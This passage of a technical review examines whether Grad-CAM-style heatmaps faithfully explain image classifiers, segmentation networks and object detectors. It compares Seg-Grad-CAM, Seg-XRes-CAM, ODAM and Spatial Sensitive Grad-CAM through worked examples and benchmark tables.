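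The argument holds even if the network relies only on the object. A classifier may use only a dog's face, and a faithful heatmap would then leave out the body. If the dog covers ten positions and the network uses three of them, the faithful heatmap has an overlap of 30%. A heatmap that covers nine of the dog's positions and two outside it has an overlap of 9/12, or 75%.

*Playing the Network Backward* likewise warns that "mask agreement is not faithfulness", and its results show the two diverging. The table compares Grad-CAM with LayerCAM, a position-wise method. Higher values are better in the first three results columns, and lower values are better in the last two, which are removal tests.

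| Method and network | Share of heat on the object | Pointing game | Share of hottest pixels on the object | Pixel flipping, first 20% | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, VGG-16 | 0.557 | 0.830 | 0.821 | 12.47 | 5.64 |
| LayerCAM, VGG-16 | 0.544 | 0.720 | 0.747 | 11.48 | 5.34 |
| Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | 0.664 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 6.15 | 4.34 |
| LayerCAM, ResNet-50 | 0.649 | 0.869 | 0.851 | 6.18 | 4.44 |

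On VGG-16, which has a dense head, Grad-CAM matched the objects better than LayerCAM on all three measures but did worse in both removal tests. On ResNet-50, where averaging has no effect at the layer used, the two methods were nearly equal. This is consistent with averaging expanding the heatmap over the object while making it less faithful. However, LayerCAM also discards negative gradients, which may explain some of the difference, and the study did not test HiResCAM. The insertion and deletion tests by Buono and colleagues also slightly favoured Grad-CAM over LayerCAM on VGG-16.

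Wang and colleagues note that removing part of an image also introduces noise, so in removal tests it is hard to tell whether the output fell because the network lost important evidence or because the image became unnatural. Grad-CAM did worse at pixel flipping than a plain map of pixel gradients on both VGG-16 (12.47 against 10.96) and ResNet-50 (6.15 against 5.91). Gradient averaging can't be the cause on ResNet-50. Grad-CAM's coarse heatmap is probably at a disadvantage when the test removes individual pixels.

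Location can still measure correctness when the tester knows which part of the image the network was able to use, as with the masked VGG-16 and DiFull. Poor overlap can also be a reason to doubt a method in ordinary cases. If a network recognises dogs against many different backgrounds, it must be using something about the dogs, so a method whose heatmaps consistently miss them is probably wrong. This reasoning can identify a very poor method, but it can't show which of two methods is better when their overlaps are 29.4% and 28.9%.

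Draelos and Carin also claim that only a mathematical proof can show whether a method is faithful. No such proof exists for HiResCAM or Grad-CAM when the network's head has several dense layers, as VGG-16's does, so researchers could not compare the two methods on these networks by that standard. Experiments that change the image or the network can still show that one method predicts the network's behaviour better than another, though they can't give certainty.

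Draelos and Carin do accept overlap as evidence about the network when the heatmap method is known to be faithful. They infer from HiResCAM's average overlaps of about 29% that their two networks made some use of backgrounds and other objects. The potted-plant example supports this, but the averages alone don't, because the network that used only three of a dog's ten positions would have an overlap of 30% without using any background. The share of heat on the object would distinguish the two cases, because it would be 100% for that network and lower for one that also relied on the background.

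## Segmentation and object detection

An image classifier scores each class once for the whole image, while a segmentation network scores every pixel and an object detector scores every box. The score for a few pixels or a single box therefore depends mostly on one part of the image. Its gradient is large there and small or zero elsewhere, but Grad-CAM still averages the gradient over the whole grid.

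Suppose the gradient is nonzero at only $n$ of the $Z$ positions, and let $\tilde g_k$ be its mean over those $n$ positions. Then

$$\alpha_k = \frac{n}{Z}\,\tilde g_k.$$

The factor $n/Z$ is the same for every feature map, so it disappears when the software rescales the heatmap. The remaining channel weights describe one small region, but Grad-CAM applies them everywhere. If the user asks about one car in a street, the heatmap highlights every car with similar features. The masked VGG-16 and the DiFull test showed the same fault after researchers restricted the networks' connections, but the ordinary design of segmentation and detection networks is enough to cause it.

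### Seg-Grad-CAM

Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, adapted Grad-CAM to segmentation with one change. The user chooses a set of pixels $R$, and the method adds up their scores for a class and explains the sum. If $y_q$ is the class score at pixel $q$, the method, Seg-Grad-CAM, computes

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_p \frac{\partial}{\partial A^k_p}\sum_{q \in R} y_q, \qquad L_p = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_p\Big).$$

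The set $R$ can be a single pixel, one object or the whole image.

Suppose a photograph shows two similar cars, and one feature map has four positions in a row. The left car covers positions 1 and 2, the right car covers positions 3 and 4, and the activations are 4, 2, 4 and 2. The user chooses some pixels on the left car, whose summed score is $2A_1 + A_2 = 10$. The gradients are 2, 1, 0 and 0. Multiplying the activations by the mean gradient, 0.75, gives a heatmap of 3, 1.5, 3 and 1.5. Half the heat lies on the right car, although removing that car's activations would leave the score at 10. If the user chose the right car instead and the gradients were 0, 0, 2 and 1, the heatmap would be the same.

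At the last layer, the choice of pixels can become irrelevant. Many segmentation networks end in a 1 × 1 convolution, which computes each pixel's score from the activations at that pixel, with the same weights everywhere:

$$y_p = b + \sum_k w_k A^k_p.$$

The gradient of the summed score is then $w_k$ inside $R$ and zero outside it. With $n$ pixels in $R$, the channel weight is $n w_k / Z$ and the heatmap is

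$$L_p = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{n}{Z}\,(y_p - b)\Big).$$

After rescaling, this heatmap is the network's score map for the class, without the bias or negative values, regardless of which pixels the user chose. Vinogradova and colleagues saw something similar in practice. Heatmaps from layers nearer the end of their network looked more like the class scores and the predicted segmentation.

*Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis* (2025) applies the method at this end of a network. It sums the scores over the predicted polyp, averages the gradients at the final decoder feature maps, and states that the heatmap "highlights the specific regions contributing to the segmentation of the polyp". If only a 1 × 1 convolution follows those maps, the heatmap repeats the prediction. It would look just as convincing if the network had found the polyp from a mark elsewhere in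 the image. Multiplying the gradients and activations element-wise, without averaging, wouldn't help at this layer, because the map would show the same scores inside $R$ and nothing outside it. Any influence from the surroundings is already in the activations.

Vinogradova and colleagues found the bottleneck more informative. They trained a U-Net on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. A U-Net shrinks the image to a small grid (the bottleneck), then enlarges it again to label each pixel. For a single pixel of the class "flat", which includes roads, the heatmap mostly highlighted similar pixels of that class. They noted that the heat can extend beyond the chosen pixel's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect its score, and suggested cutting the heatmap off there. This would remove the heat that is certainly wrong, but it would leave the heat on a second car, which often lies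 within the receptive field.

When they chose all pixels and the class "sky", the hottest area was a tree, and they suggested that trees may help the network predict sky. This is plausible, and covering the tree would test it. Gradient averaging may also contribute to the heat on the tree, as it can at any layer well before the output, even when $R$ is the whole image.

### Local weights for segmentation

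Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau (2023), in *Seg-XRes-CAM*, replaced the single average with local ones, taking HiResCAM as their model. Their method divides each feature map's gradients into windows, reduces each window to its mean or its maximum, and enlarges the result to the original grid. If $g^k$ is the grid of gradients of the summed score, the heatmap is

$$L_p = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \big[\mathrm{Up}(\mathrm{Pool}(g^k))\big]_p \, A^k_p\Big).$$

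This method produces the element-wise map when each window covers one position, and is the same as Seg-Grad-CAM when a single window covers the whole grid and the pooling rule is the mean. The table shows the results for the two cars, with the pooled gradients enlarged by copying their values.

| Pooling of the gradients | Weights | Heatmap | Heat on the right car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all four (Seg-Grad-CAM) | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 3, 1.5, 3, 1.5 | 50% |
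| Mean of each two | 1.5, 1.5, 0, 0 | 6, 3, 0, 0 | 0% |
| Maximum of each two | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 8, 4, 0, 0 | 0% |
| None (element-wise map) | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 8, 2, 0, 0 | 0% |

All three local versions leave the right car dark, but only the element-wise map matches the contributions of 8 and 2. The other two would highlight the right car if a window covered parts of both cars. At a bottleneck with few positions, even a small window can cover a large part of the image. Maximum pooling can also make a feature that lowers the score appear to raise it. If a window contains gradients of 2 and −3, both positions get a weight of 2.

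Hasany and colleagues tested Seg-XRes-CAM on photographs with DeepLabV3, a common segmentation network, and on abdominal CT scans with a U-Net and a transformer-based network. They explained the networks' predictions for a point on the leftmost of several cars, the right-hand bird of a group, and regions of a stomach and a liver. Seg-Grad-CAM's heatmaps showed little sign of which region was being explained, while Seg-XRes-CAM's were more local. The researchers also ran RISE with 2,000 random masks per explanation, and its heatmaps looked more like Seg-XRes-CAM's than Seg-Grad-CAM's. This agreement is useful because RISE changes the image and uses no gradients, but they judged it by eye on a few examples.

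Hasany and colleagues also tested whether the highlighted area was enough for the network to segment the chosen object. They hid everything with heat below 0.2 and compared the new prediction with the original using the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. Maximum pooling gave higher Dice scores than mean pooling in their examples, and for one bird it avoided a complete failure. But it left more of the image visible, which makes the task easier. They acknowledge that their heatmaps are often too fine to cover enough of the image, and suggest widening the hot regions afterwards. That might help the network recognise the object in a masked image, but it would add heat at positions the gradients did not highlight.

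*Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) makes the same correction without pooling. Its method, Seg-HiRes-Grad-CAM, combines the summed pixel scores of Seg-Grad-CAM with HiResCAM's element-wise product, which corresponds to Seg-XRes-CAM with windows of one position. The paper applies it to street scenes, kidney scans and dental X-rays.

### One box among several

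In object detection, the user usually wants to know why the network drew a particular box. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, considered Grad-CAM unsuitable for this and modified it to localise the explanation of each detection. Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, show a photograph in which Grad-CAM highlights every person, although the heatmap was meant to explain the detection of only one. They attribute this to Grad-CAM's single weight per channel, which makes the heatmap explain the class "person" rather than one detected person.

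Some detectors make the error easy to identify. Faster R-CNN proposes candidate boxes, cuts the matching region for each out of the feature maps, and classifies that region. With the candidate box held fixed, the class score has a gradient of zero outside the region. Heat outside it therefore marks feature-map positions the classifier did not use, as in DiFull. The image pixels under that heat can still affect the score, as they could in the masked VGG-16.

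Zhao and Chan's method, ODAM, keeps the gradient at each position and smooths the gradients with a Gaussian blur whose width depends on the size of the detected object. This resembles Seg-XRes-CAM with mean pooling, except that ODAM's windows overlap and have soft edges. ODAM takes about 2 milliseconds per explanation, while D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors, takes about three minutes with 5,000 masks. ODAM can also explain a single coordinate of the box, because it works on any output that has a gradient.

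In crowded scenes, ODAM's heatmaps can still highlight neighbouring objects. To reduce this, Zhao and Chan trained detectors with an additional penalty that makes heatmaps for the same object similar and heatmaps for different objects distinct. The resulting heatmaps look better separated, but they explain the retrained detector rather than the original, which may have relied on the neighbouring objects.

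### Adding a spatial factor

Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM, which Yamauchi and Ishikawa introduced in 2022, keeps Grad-CAM's channel weight and multiplies it by a second factor for each position:

$$L_p = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_p S^k_p\Big), \qquad S^k_p = \frac{|g^k_p|}{\max_q |g^k_q|}.$$

Here the gradients are those of the chosen box's class score. The spatial factor $S^k_p$ is 1 where the gradient of feature map $k$ is largest in magnitude and 0 where the gradient is zero. If the earlier example concerned a box around the left car, the factors would be 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the heatmap would be 3, 0.75, 0 and 0. The right car would get no heat, and the heat at the left car's two positions would have the same 4 to 1 ratio as their contributions.

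With several feature maps, the heatmap can differ from the actual contributions to the score. Compared with the element-wise map, the formula scales each feature map by the ratio of its mean gradient to its largest absolute gradient. If the gradient is positive, this ratio is 1 for a feature that matters equally everywhere and $1/Z$ for a feature that matters at only one position. A feature that matters only in a small area therefore appears faint in the heatmap, even if it adds a lot to the score.

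In *Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++*, Yamauchi (2024) noted a related problem. The channel weight depends on how much space a feature occupies, and the heatmap may highlight only part of what matters. For a detected teddy bear, the original method highlighted a small area near the nose. The new version replaces the mean gradient with a weighted sum of the positive gradients, as in Grad-CAM++, adapts the formula to the region the detector uses for the box, and leaves the spatial factor unchanged. Its heatmap for the teddy bear also highlights the eyes and ears.

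Neither version handles negative evidence correctly, because the spatial factor ignores the gradient's sign. Suppose the gradients in the two-car example are 2, −3, 0 and 0, so positions 1 and 2 contribute 8 and −6. The mean gradient is negative, so the original method produces a blank heatmap. The successor gives the feature map a positive weight, with spatial factors of 2/3 and 1, so position 2 gets 43% of the heat even though its contribution is negative.

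Yamauchi compared six methods on photographs from COCO, a standard detection dataset, using Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50. The deletion and insertion tests measured the probability of the detected class, and lower scores are better for deletion. In the pointing game, the hottest pixel had to lie within the outline of the detected object, so a hottest pixel on another object of the same class counted as an error. The last column gives the share of heat inside the detected object's outline.

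| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Pointing game | Heat on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.201 | 0.650 | 0.330 | 0.08 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.104 | 0.853 | 0.563 | 0.09 |
| D-RISE | 0.154 | 0.781 | 0.505 | 0.070 |
| ODAM | 0.113 | 0.745 | 0.804 | 0.546 |
| Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM | 0.071 | 0.916 | 0.769 | 0.509 |
| Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++ | 0.055 | 0.942 | 0.880 | 0.512 |

Adding the spatial factor to Grad-CAM raised the share of heat on the object from 8% to about 51%. It also greatly improved the deletion and insertion results, whereas switching to HiResCAM on VGG-16 had not. Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM differs from Grad-CAM only in the spatial factor and the smoothing that Yamauchi applied to it, so these results are good evidence that discarding the gradient's location harms heatmaps for object detection.

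However, heatmaps with more of their heat on the object did not always do better in the removal tests. Grad-CAM++ put only 9% of its heat on the object, compared with 55% for ODAM, yet it did better in both tests. It also did better when Yamauchi used a score that took the position of the box into account, possibly because these tests use only the order of the pixels, so a heatmap can spread its heat widely and still rank the important pixels first. The comparison covers only one detector and gives no margins of error, and Yamauchi also developed the winning method.

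A detector may also use an object's surroundings for good reason, for example if it recognises a keyboard partly by the monitor behind it. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for detectors, credits Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM with highlighting only the specific object even when the model "has used surrounding areas for decision-making". Such a heatmap would be unfaithful, because it leaves out areas the model used.

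### Testing segmentation heatmaps by intervention

A segmentation benchmark published in 2026 tests whether heatmaps that look precise are also faithful. It changes parts of the image and measures how the network's output responds inside and outside the target region. It also measures how stable the heatmaps are under small disturbances and how long they take to compute. The benchmark uses three pretrained networks (DeepLabV3, FCN and LRASPP) and two sets of photographs, with 6 completed runs on PASCAL VOC and 11 on the related SBD.

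Two of the four methods tested, GPA and EGA, use only gradients, apparently pooled in GPA and element-wise in EGA, judging by their abbreviations. GPA did better at insertion, with an average gain of 0.281 against 0.226 on SBD and 0.123 against 0.060 on PASCAL VOC. The differences are uncertain, since the standard deviations on SBD were almost 0.2 for both methods. In the benchmark, broader heatmaps also tended to score higher at insertion even if they were less selective in the other tests, so GPA's lead is weak evidence of faithfulness.

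EGA's off-target effect (lower is better) varied widely between networks on PASCAL VOC. It was about 0.116 for LRASPP, 0.265 for FCN and 2.565 for DeepLabV3, whose value was high with both random seeds. Keeping gradients in place evidently does not ensure that changing the highlighted pixels affects only the target. This is expected in a deep network, because one pixel can influence the labels of many others.

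The benchmark's own method, Dual-Evidence Attribution, combines gradients with the measured effect of changing image regions and gives more heat to places where the two agree. It beat the gradient-only methods at deletion in all completed runs, but it needs extra passes through the network. Its insertion gain on SBD was 0.114, less than half of GPA's. It also missed parts of thin objects and sometimes highlighted textured regions next to the target. For segmentation, local weights reliably remove heat from positions with no gradient, but the benchmark does not clearly show that they predict the effect of changing the image better than averaged weights do.
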